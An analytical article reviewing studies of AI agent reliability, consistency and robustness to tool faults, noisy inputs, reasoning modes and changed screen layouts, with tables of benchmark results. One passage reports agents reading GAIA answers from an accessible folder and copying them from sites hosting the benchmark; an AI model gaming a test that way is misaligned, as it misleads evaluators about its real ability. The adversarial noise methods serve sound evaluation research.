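The overall score is an average of three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3
- robustness = (fault + environment + paraphrase) / 3

Consistency is high if repeated runs of a task end the same way, involve similar actions and use similar amounts of resources. Predictability is high if the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Each of the three components of robustness is the agent's accuracy under perturbation divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. Two of these components, faults and environment changes, each count for one ninth of the overall reliability score. A new model that raised both from 0.90 to 1.00 would therefore gain only about 0.02 in overall reliability.

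Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, lists the component scores of all fifteen agents. The table below sorts the agents by accuracy and averages their scores in groups of five.

| | Five most accurate | Middle five | Five least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 56% | 33% |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
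| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Robustness to environment changes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Accuracy more than doubles from the bottom group to the top, while reliability rises by 0.12. Part of this contrast arises because the bottom group's reliability is already 0.73, which leaves only 0.27 to gain. The top group closes about 44% of that gap to a perfect score, compared with about 66% of the gap for accuracy. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw numbers.

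Nearly half of the gap between the top group of agents' reliability and a perfect score comes from inconsistency, and about two fifths comes from low predictability. Faults and environment changes together account for less than 3%.

Predictability has improved unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues found that *calibration*, the match between an agent's average confidence and its average success, is noticeably better in recent models. *Discrimination* measures whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. It has generally improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or even declined on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80% accuracy, has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. This is a concern for users who need to know which answers to check, but it doesn't mean that the agent would fail if a website changed.

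The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Princeton explains that an earlier preprint mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the preprint's figures understate agents' consistency.

### Disturbances that most models survive

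Eight of the fifteen agents have a perfect fault score, including the three least accurate. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between accuracy and the fault score is about −0.08, which is almost no relationship. One reason is that automatic retries leave only about 2% of tool calls with a lasting fault. The other is that nine tenths of the faults are explicit, such as timeouts and server errors, so only about one call in 500 ends up returning incomplete, malformed or empty data.

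If typical tasks take about ten tool calls, the high fault scores mean that even weak models recover from most of these errors. On a task of that length, a model that never recovered from a lasting fault would keep about 81% of its successes, but the average agent kept 97%. However, these faults are much gentler than those in other tests.

Environment scores, in contrast, rise with accuracy. The rank correlation is about 0.63, above the roughly 0.52 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with fifteen agents. This is the study's most direct evidence that stronger models are less brittle, but there are two reasons for caution.

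The first is the cap on the ratio, which lowers the scores of weak agents most because their few successes make the ratio noisier. If a disturbance has no effect on an agent but its ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 10%, the cap lowers its score by about four points, and the top and bottom groups differ by only seven. The cap probably isn't the whole explanation, since it also applies to the fault scores, and the three weakest agents got perfect fault scores.

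The second is that the environment test on GAIA also rewords the question. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, "What is the population of Paris in 2024-01-15?" becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." Some of what the study counts as robustness to the environment is therefore robustness to paraphrase.

The trends over release dates are also more encouraging than the headline result. Rabanser and colleagues report only marginal improvement on most of their measures, but list robustness on GAIA among the exceptions. Since the fault and environment scores were already high, much of that gain may have come from paraphrase, which had the most room to improve. On *τ-bench*, the ceiling effect would hide most progress on faults and environment changes.

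Models still differ in how sensitive they are to paraphrase. The tracker's scores range from 0.76 to 0.96 and correlate only weakly with accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.15). Most of the frontier models handled reworded requests well on *τ-bench*, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because the airline tasks in *τ-bench* allow only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading has little effect, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a completely different web search. If they are right, a model that looks robust in a tightly controlled environment may be much less so on the open web.

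Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice. They did not test schema migrations (reorganized databases), new versions of an API, or documents whose layout shifts. They also ran the environment test at medium intensity. Their severe setting, which shortens "flight_number" to "flt_no", restructures nested data and adds noise to what the tools return, might have shown clearer differences between the models.

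The mild test also weakens another of their findings. On GAIA, fault and environment robustness stayed about the same from easy questions to hard ones. They take this as a hint that robustness depends more on a model's architecture or training than on how well it reasons about a task, but disturbances that hardly affect any model would produce the same pattern.

The study is therefore weak evidence that newer models are as brittle as older ones when their environment changes. It isn't strong evidence of progress either, though the small differences mostly favor the more capable models.

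The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are much more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same fifteen agents, so it didn't cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

Princeton also closed several ways agents could find the GAIA answers. Correct answers were in a folder that the agents could open, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. A reformatted date is unlikely to affect an agent that copies its answer, so these leaks could have inflated robustness as well as accuracy in earlier results.

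### Larger models and reasoning models

According to Rabanser and colleagues, larger models are generally more robust, better calibrated and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its behavior varies more from run to run.

Another explanation is that the consistency formula scores an agent that always fails as highly as one that always succeeds. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, has the fifth-highest consistency of outcomes (0.80). When agents are grouped by accuracy, average consistency is 0.81 in the top group, 0.67 in the middle and 0.71 in the bottom. One would expect this pattern if weak agents reliably fail, strong agents reliably succeed, and those in between do some of each. A small model can therefore score higher on consistency than a larger one without being more useful.

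Here too, "larger" means higher in a company's product line, because these companies rarely publish parameter counts. The study's category of smaller, efficient models includes both the oldest model in the comparison, Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so comparing the categories doesn't separate the effect of size from that of age.

Differences in release date also complicate the comparison between reasoning models and the others. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable, although they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. The reasoning models were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on *τ-bench*. Four of the six reasoning models came out in November 2025 or later, compared with three of the nine others. Only GPT-5.2 appears both with and without extra reasoning, and one pair isn't enough to separate the effect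 of reasoning from that of a newer model.

### The newest models on repeated runs

Two benchmarks from November 2026 include newer models, but both measure repeatability (whether a model succeeds again when nothing has changed) rather than robustness to perturbation. An agent that always changes the flight on the original website but never manages it on a redesigned one is repeatable but brittle. If an agent succeeds half the time on both versions, it is unreliable, but the redesign doesn't lower its success rate.

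*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for four people. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it is closed for a private event. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five scaffolds.

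GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. It passed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three tries, and 48.8% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed about 24% all three times (0.625³). So Astra reliably succeeds on some tasks, reliably fails on others, and has mixed results on about a quarter.

The last column of the table shows the share of each model's successful attempts that came on tasks it passed all three times.

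| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed three times out of three | Share of successes on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
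| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

Stronger models are more repeatable by this measure, partly because a model that usually succeeds is more likely to succeed three times in a row. But single-attempt success doesn't explain all of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full pass almost the same share of single attempts, yet Opus is more repeatable (63% against 55%).

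Grading errors also make the models' results look less repeatable than they are. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. An attempt also failed if it missed any single requirement. In the restaurant task, the agent chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because the agent didn't name all the files it had relied on.

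Tasks with conflicting and outdated files, such as the restaurant task, can't show how much the clutter lowers a model's score, because they have no tidy versions for comparison. A rescoring by Koc and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. Without the requirements about outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 62.5% to 70.8% and GPT-6 Luna's from 18.8% to 30.6%. Those requirements therefore remove 12% of the successes Astra would otherwise have had and 39% of Luna's. But removing the requirements about naming sources instead gives almost the same result, 11% for Astra and 41% for Luna, so the weaker model probably loses more to any extra requirement, whether or not it concerns outdated files.

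DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of why repeatability can't be used to measure robustness. It ranked last in *ShellBench* for tasks passed on all three attempts, yet it lost only 4.4% of its APEX-Agents score under perturbation in Xu and colleagues' comparison. This is only an illustration, because the tasks and scaffolds differ and the exact model versions may too.

The other new benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), is further from agent work because models answer in a single turn without tools. It tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to be right consistently across both the variants and repeated runs.

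The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Repetition alone would cause most of this drop. A model that is right 96% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right about 85% of the time, and at 98% the figure is about 92%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that small changes to a question confuse the best models. Weaker models did far worse, with strict scores as low as 18.6%. *Humanity's First Exam* and *ShellBench* count only repeated success as consistency, which helps explain why stronger models look more consistent in them than in the Princeton study, which also counts repeated failure.

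*Humanity's First Exam* is also a poor measure of progress between generations. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. As with ImageNet-A, this selection lowers the scores of those models, so newer models would score somewhat better even if they were no more reliable in general.

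## Does reasoning make agents more robust to noisy observations?

Rabanser and colleagues ran only one model, GPT-5.2, both with and without extra reasoning. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran eight models both ways while giving them damaged tool results and confusing requests. They conclude that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related, and that thinking models were less robust than the others in most scenarios. Their published scores are more mixed. On customer-service tasks, turning thinking on usually reduced the share of successes that a model lost to faulty tools. On search questions, it made little difference to five of the eight models, hurt two and helped one.

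The tasks came from existing benchmarks. τ²-bench is the successor to *τ-bench*, and VitaBench covers everyday errands such as ordering a delivery. The search questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and an agent can answer them only by combining facts from several documents.

In one example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the correct record shows an economy ticket with one bag. *User noise* changes the question. For instance, the customer may suggest that the answer is either one or three. *Tool noise* changes what the agent reads when it looks up the reservation. The lookup may fail with a server error, omit the cabin class, or bury the answer among timestamps and log numbers. It may also return a false record of a first-class ticket with three bags, or add a misleading note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra luggage free. The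 search questions involve no conversation with a user, so they have only tool noise.

A language model wrote the noise by following a prompt, and Wang and colleagues adjusted that prompt to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent:

θ* = the θ that maximizes loss(A, G(x; θ)), subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here x is a task, G is the model that writes the noise, θ is its prompt and A is the reference agent. The condition on the right rules out noise that makes the task impossible. With the false luggage record, for example, the agent must still be able to get the true one, perhaps by repeating the lookup. After finding the best prompt, the researchers used it unchanged for every model.

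Freezing the prompt keeps the test from adapting to each model, but the choice of reference agent could still bias it. The researchers give o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as their example of a reference. Noise that causes errors in o3 may also cause errors in models that reason like it, just as the photographs in ImageNet-A were hardest for models like ResNet-50. This bias would make thinking models look worse than they are. It can't have been overwhelming, because o3 lost the smallest share of its successes to tool noise on τ²-bench of any model tested (19%).

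Each model attempted every task four times. Noise reduced the models' successes by 20.8% on average, and tool noise did much more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, the published scores show average losses of 35% from tool noise and 11% from user noise. Wang and colleagues count 24 models, but their main table has 25 entries. Eight models appear twice, once in each mode, so the table covers 17 different models. The newest is GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and later models may behave differently.

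### The same models with thinking on and off

Wang and colleagues compared all the thinking entries with all the others, but those groups contain different models. The eight models that appear in both groups allow a better comparison. The table shows their relative degradation under tool noise without and with thinking, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | τ²-bench | VitaBench | Search |
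|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% to 22% | 17% to 20% | 15% to 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% to 33% | 23% to 16% | 21% to 21% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35% to 25% | 20% to 18% | 17% to 23% |
| GLM-4.5 | 32% to 30% | 29% to 26% | 18% to 18% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40% to 36% | 36% to 28% | 23% to 33% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 39% to 37% | 24% to 10% | 23% to 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% to 38% | 31% to 31% | 19% to 19% |
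| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% to 47% | 38% to 52% | 29% to 19% |
| Average of these eight | 37% to 33% | 27% to 25% | 21% to 21% |
| Average of all 25 entries, by group | 38% to 31% | 26% to 21% | 18% to 22% |

On τ²-bench, six of the eight models lost a smaller share with thinking on. On VitaBench, five lost a smaller share, one was unchanged, and two lost a larger share. The search results were mixed, with a large increase for Qwen3-Max, a smaller one for GLM-4.6 and a large decrease for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

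The bottom two rows show how much the mix of models matters. On search, thinking raises the loss by about four points when the two groups are compared, but by less than one point among models that ran both ways. Most of the apparent harm comes from models that appear in only one group. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 have no thinking entry and lost 7% and 0% on search, respectively. GPT-5.2 and o3 have only a thinking entry, and each lost about 24%. The group comparison also exaggerates the benefit of thinking on τ²-bench, showing a seven-point reduction in loss, compared with about four points among models that ran both ways.

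Neither comparison supports the claim that thinking models are less robust in most scenarios. Even as a group, they lost a smaller share of their performance than the other models on τ²-bench and VitaBench, under both kinds of noise. Wang and colleagues may have reached their conclusion through a different calculation. They compared narrower scenarios, such as airline and delivery tasks, and defined robustness as the relative change in any of several metrics, including success rate, token count and step count.

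They also propose a stricter score that counts a success only if a language model judges every intermediate step to be valid. This could put thinking models at a disadvantage, since they may give the judge more reasoning to object to, but the scores in the main table are ordinary success rates.

All of these figures come from the February preprint. ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted *AgentNoiseBench*, lists an abstract and summary for the paper, but neither contains any figures or mentions thinking models.

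Some of the differences between pairs could be due to chance. If the published margins are standard deviations over the four runs, the improvements on τ²-bench are 4.6 times their standard error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.5 times for GLM-4.6. The increases on search are less certain, at 1.8 times their standard error for Qwen3-Max and 1.4 times for GLM-4.6. These estimates account only for variation between runs, not for the choice of tasks.

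Qwen3-Max's result on search has another possible explanation. Thinking raised its clean score from 31% to 49%, so its successes probably included more long searches, which are easier to disrupt. Its perturbed score with thinking was 33%, still above its clean score of 31% without thinking. Across the eight models and three kinds of task, thinking raised the score under tool noise in 17 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only two. Agents in noisy environments would therefore usually do better with thinking on, even where it adds no robustness.

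When the noise came from confusing users, thinking reduced the relative loss for four of the eight models and increased it for the other four, on both τ²-bench and VitaBench. Thinking may help less here because most models already handled unclear requests fairly well. Wang and colleagues suggest that models can often use general knowledge to work out what a badly worded request means, but can't infer a reservation's details if the lookup fails.

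### Are the pairs really the same model?

Comparing a model's scores with thinking on and off isolates the effect of reasoning only if the setting changes how the model reasons and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in the two modes never differ by more than one point, so turning thinking off may have changed very little about how the model worked. ByteDance gives the thinking version of Doubao-Seed-1.6 a separate name, so the two versions may differ in more than a setting. Qwen3-Max's clean score on τ²-bench rises from 57% to 87% with thinking, a much larger gain than any other model's, so its two entries might also be different versions.

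Even a built-in switch between thinking and non-thinking modes may not separate them completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) examines whether models trained in both modes can switch between them, and treats a reliable non-thinking mode as not yet achieved. If a model still reasons at length with thinking off, the measured effect of thinking will be too small. The paper also recommends remeasuring the separation whenever the mix of training data changes, so a switch that works in GLM-4.5 might work less well in GLM-4.6.

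The two Claude models and the two GLM models offer the cleanest comparisons between thinking on and thinking off. With thinking on, all four lost a smaller share of their score to noise on τ²-bench, and three of the four did on VitaBench. On search, two barely changed and two did somewhat worse.

The full table also provides evidence on whether stronger models are less brittle in general. Across the 25 entries, the rank correlation between a model's clean score and the share of that score it kept under tool noise is about 0.51 on τ²-bench and 0.41 on VitaBench, but −0.14 on search. Eight models appear twice, so the entries aren't independent and the usual significance tests don't apply. Still, the first two correlations are hard to reconcile with the statement that ability and robustness are unrelated, and they are somewhat higher than those Xu and colleagues found across ten models.

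### Does reasoning turn noise into evidence?

Wang and colleagues base their explanation of this finding on the models' written reasoning. The reasoning models often mistook a bad result for an important clue and built an argument around it. In the luggage example, an agent might read that passengers on similar routes get free upgrades, infer that the customer has been upgraded, and conclude that three bags are allowed. Each step follows from the one before, but the answer is wrong. The researchers attribute this tendency to training. Developers usually remove errors and irrelevant material from the data they use to train reasoning models, so a model would have learned that everything in a problem matters.

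The researchers measured the success rates and observed the false arguments, but they don't report how many runs contained one or whether models with thinking off made the same mistake less often. The role of cleaned training data is a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing two models whose training differed only in whether it included noisy problems.

Their detailed search results allow a rough test of this explanation. If reasoning leads models to treat noise as evidence, thinking should do the most harm when a tool returns false facts, and little or none when it returns an obvious error. Two of the paired models have complete results for each type of noise on both sets of search questions, and both fit the prediction. Thinking seems to have hurt with silent faults, as the loss from false facts rose from 12% without thinking to 27% with it for GLM-4.6, and from 14% to 28% for Gemini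 2.5 Flash. It seems to have helped with explicit faults, as the loss from failed calls fell from 64% to 50% for GLM-4.6 and from 73% to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same pattern doesn't appear in customer service. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the loss from false facts went from 35% to 33% for Qwen3-Max and from 36% to 39% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. A customer-service agent can often compare a suspicious record with the customer's account or look it up again. In search, a false sentence in a document may be the only source for a fact the answer depends on, so an agent that reasons carefully from it will still reach the wrong answer.

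This test is only suggestive, because the scores by type of noise vary a lot between runs and some of the detailed tables contain apparent copying errors. The airline scores for ambiguous requests reappear almost unchanged as the scores for misleading tool results, and on one set of search questions GPT-3.5 Turbo has exactly the same scores as two much newer DeepSeek models. However, the search figures for GLM-4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash average to within about two points of those in the main table.

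Reasoning can also make a search fail when the tools work. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model succeeded with thinking off and failed with it on. In one, the thinking model wrote a query to confirm a strong belief it already had about part of the question, while the non-thinking model wrote a neutral query and found the answer in a single call. In another, the thinking model reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. These cases were chosen to illustrate how thinking hurts, so they don't show how often it does. But an agent that searches for confirmation would be especially vulnerable to a false result that agrees with what it already believes.

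A larger test of distracting text supports the same explanation. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took questions and tasks from eleven datasets and added an unrelated document, an unrelated conversation, or a "hard negative" (a passage written to look relevant without helping). The seven models they tested, all reasoning models, did worse. The researchers report that accuracy with distractors fell as the reasoning got longer. They also found that the models gave disproportionate attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes) to the distractors, especially when answering wrongly.

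Longer reasoning may not be the cause of those errors. Models tend to write more when a question is hard for them, so long reasoning and wrong answers would go together even if the extra reasoning did no harm. To test whether it does, researchers would have to give the same model the same question with a small and a large reasoning budget. The distractors also came with the question instead of in the results of a tool call, so they only approximate a noisy environment.

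Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can pull down almost by itself. Most of the drop comes from the model's score on retail tasks, which fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the eleven datasets, the loss is about 45%. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost between 21% and 29% to hard negatives, while the three smaller models lost between 36% and 45%. So among these reasoning models, the more capable ones were generally less brittle.

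When Lee and colleagues let reasoning models use document search and a calculator over several steps, the resulting agents did better than the models without tools on clean questions but worse when distractors were present. The researchers suggest that an agent treats what its tools return as reliable, and that early mistakes become assumptions in later steps. Wang and colleagues' timing experiment is consistent with this explanation. Across models with different approaches to reasoning, noise did the most damage in the middle of a run, when an agent has already formed an understanding of the task but still has important choices to make.

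### What rising entropy can show

Wang and colleagues also tried to observe the effect of noise from inside the model, by measuring how uncertain it was at each step. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability p to every possible next one. Entropy summarizes how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero if one token has a probability of 1.

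The researchers sampled 50 runs from six scenarios and tracked the entropy at each step. Without noise, entropy fell as the agent settled on a solution. With user noise, it started high, as expected if the agent first had to work out what the customer wanted. With tool noise, it rose in the middle of the run and stayed high to the end.

High entropy doesn't by itself mean that reasoning has broken down. An agent that can't reach the reservation system should be uncertain, and it would be more worrying if it stayed confident. The later steps are also hard to compare because only long runs reach them, and in those runs the task was probably difficult or something went wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis shows a correlation between noise and instability but gives little insight into causes.

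The entropy results also don't fit well with the paper's explanation of why reasoning fails. Uncertainty stayed high with noise, but a model that had mistaken a false record for a clue and built a convincing argument on it should have become more certain as it went on, as it does on a clean task. Some agents may have been confidently wrong while others were lost, and averaging across runs would hide the difference. Plotting entropy separately for successful and failed runs under each type of noise would show whether false facts produce misplaced confidence.

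### Training to reason and reasoning for longer

The conjecture about cleaned data is about how developers train reasoning models, whereas switching thinking on changes only how a finished model works. The closest test of training in *AgentNoiseBench* is its comparison of DeepSeek-V3-0324 with DeepSeek-R1-0528. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model but gave R1 extensive training in reasoning. Under tool noise, R1 lost a slightly smaller share of its score than V3 on τ²-bench (30% against 34%) and a much smaller share on VitaBench (7% against 32%). On search, R1 lost 21% of its score and V3 lost nothing, but V3 scored only 21% without noise, and R1 still scored higher under noise (26% against 22%). The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

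More reasoning effort helped little in the one recent study that gave false information to the same model at different effort levels. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of software bugs that didn't exist, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at the highest setting. The 4.3-point gain is smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is about seven points. Changing the prompt helped more, and the paper concludes that the agents needed to be told that doing nothing was acceptable, not to think harder.

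The paper also reports no significant rank correlation between effort and success, but four effort settings are too few for this test to reach significance. Four settings can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those are a perfect increase or decrease, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Effort may therefore still have a small benefit. The false information was also in the instruction rather than in a tool result, and Wang and colleagues' pairs show no consistent benefit from thinking when the false information is in the instruction either.

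Higher reasoning effort may help more when the tools are at fault. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classified what agents did in their reasoning at different levels of effort. At higher levels, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already had, and a larger share on fetching, interpreting and checking information and recovering from problems. Those activities would reveal a bad tool result, but the analysis does not show whether the extra reasoning rescued runs with faulty tools.

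Thinking doesn't reliably improve every part of an agent's work, even when the environment works normally. *ToolSearcher* (2026) turned thinking on and off in three general-purpose models that had to find the right tools for a request, and they didn't choose better tools overall with it on. The paper suggests that extra reasoning can broaden a search until it drifts away from the function the user needs. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested agents that see and move through simulated spaces, thinking improved perception and planning but lowered success on tasks that required precise actions, such as aligning with an object. Similarly, an agent that operates a screen can understand a page and still click in the wrong place.

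## Do larger models cope better with changed screens and layouts?

An agent that operates a screen has to turn its decision into a click. Some agents work from a screenshot alone. The scaffold scales the image to a size the model accepts, and an image encoder cuts it into small squares and turns each one into numbers that the model reads along with the instruction. The model then writes the position of its click as text, one token at a time. Qwen3-VL, a family of general-purpose models from Alibaba, writes positions on a scale from 0 to 999 whatever the size of the screen, so a button 1,200 pixels from the left edge of a 1,920-pixel-wide screen is at about 625. The scaffold converts the position back to pixels and clicks there, which works if the point falls inside the button.

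Other agents also get the page's code, which lists its buttons, links and text fields. The model picks an item from the list, and the scaffold looks up where to click.

A redesigned page can break either process. If the airline's "Change flight" button moves, an agent that picks from the list still clicks the right place, but an agent that relies on a screenshot has to find the button again. If the button shrinks, a small error in the written position can make the click miss. If a pop-up covers the button, the agent has to deal with the pop-up before it can click the button, even if the button is still on the list. Moving or shrinking the button mainly tests grounding, while covering it tests planning.

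Models of the same size can differ a lot in how much they depend on fine detail. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested OS-Atlas and UGround, two models trained to find elements on screens. Both have about 7 billion parameters and started from the same general model, Qwen2-VL. When the researchers limited the images to about 200,000 pixels, the number in a 448-by-448 square, OS-Atlas's success rate fell from 82% to 45%, a relative drop of 46%. UGround's fell from 87% to 70%, a relative drop of 19%. Ordinary blur, noise and color changes lowered either model's success rate by about five points at most.

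### The same page at 70% zoom

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) took 390 steps from saved copies of real websites and displayed each page in four versions: the original, one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text, and one with new styling and reordered buttons. The researchers checked by hand that the target was still correct and unambiguous in all four. The model had to make a single click, following either a direct instruction ("click 'Submit'") or a relational one ("click the button above 'Email'").

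The three models tested all have 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL is a general-purpose model, UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with extensive further training on interfaces, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate clicks. The comparison therefore holds size fixed and varies the training, although each model also kept its own prompt and answer format. The table shows the percentage of correct clicks before and after zooming out, and the relative drop.

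| Model | Direct instruction | Loss | Relational instruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 to 83.6 | 3.8% | 45.0 to 40.1 | 10.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 to 84.9 | 6.7% | 35.0 to 29.6 | 15.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 to 89.2 | 3.9% | 65.8 to 57.8 | 12.2% |

Zooming out lowered all three models' scores, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of twelve comparisons (three models, two kinds of instruction, with and without written reasoning). UI-TARS-1.5 lost the largest share of its successes under both kinds of instruction. But the drops differ between models by at most three points, and with 390 pages each drop has a standard error of about 1 to 2.5 points, so the results don't reliably rank the models. Still, there is no sign that interface training made UI-TARS-1.5 less sensitive to zoom than the general model it came from.

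Changing the instruction had a much larger effect than changing the page. On the original pages, UI-TARS-1.5 found 91% of elements when the instruction named them, but only 35% when it described their position relative to something else. The general model did worse with names and better with relative positions. Although only the instruction changed, the result suggests that the extra training taught UI-TARS-1.5 to match names to elements without teaching it how a page is arranged. GTA1 did much better on relational instructions, so further training can reverse the loss. Written reasoning also helped UI-TARS-1.5 with these instructions, but it lowered GTA1's accuracy in every condition.

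The other two visual changes had little effect on average. New styling with reordered buttons caused a significant drop in one of twelve comparisons, and smaller text caused none. Many individual results still changed. Of 4,680 matched pairs with new styling, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so the losses and gains nearly canceled out. With zoom, 485 got worse and 241 got better. Some of the changes seen with new styling might also occur between two runs on an identical page, so it's unclear how many the styling caused.

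### Do models remember where buttons used to be?

When Wang, Sikka and colleagues zoomed out, they saw models click on whatever was now in the place where the target had been at normal size. They concluded that the models had memorized positions instead of learning what the elements do.

This mistake is surprising because the model is given only the zoomed screenshot, not the original. If it is biased toward the old position, that bias must come from training. The saved websites come from a public dataset released in 2023, so a model's training data may include some of the same pages. The model may also have learned from millions of other pages that a search box is usually near the top and a menu on the left.

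The paper describes these clicks but doesn't count them, and zooming changes more than position. At 70% zoom, a button covers only 49% of its original area, so a slightly inaccurate click that used to land inside it may now miss. Reordering the buttons should also mislead a model that clicks on remembered positions, yet it caused almost no net loss. (The reordering may not have moved most targets very far.)

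One way to settle whether memorized positions explain part of the loss would be to count how often wrong clicks land on the target's old position, and compare that with how often clicks land there on pages where the target was never in that spot. Another would be to move the target without resizing it. Until someone does this, memorized positions are a plausible explanation for part of the loss. Light fine-tuning on altered pages did not remove the loss.

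### Size helps general-purpose models more consistently

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models at two or more sizes. They added harmless icons to 885 screenshots without covering the target, and asked each model for one click. In one condition the icons were random, and in the others the researchers selected icons likely to distract a model. Each model had up to 15 attempts per screenshot, with different icons each time. The score is the share of screenshots on which a model missed at least once, among those it got right with no icons added.

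The table averages the two sets of selected icons, and lower numbers are better. All the families except Qwen3-VL are interface specialists, meaning general models that their developers trained further on screens and clicks.

| Family | Starting model | 2B | 4B | 7B or 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | (general-purpose) | 38.4% | 31.4% | 32.3% | 25.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | 42.0% | 35.4% | 28.9% | 29.3% |
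| UI-Venus-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | 35.7% | | 31.9% | |
| EvoCUA | Qwen3-VL | | | 40.0% | 38.1% |
| GUI-Owl | Qwen2.5-VL | | | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| OpenCUA | Qwen2.5-VL | | | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | | | 33.7% | |

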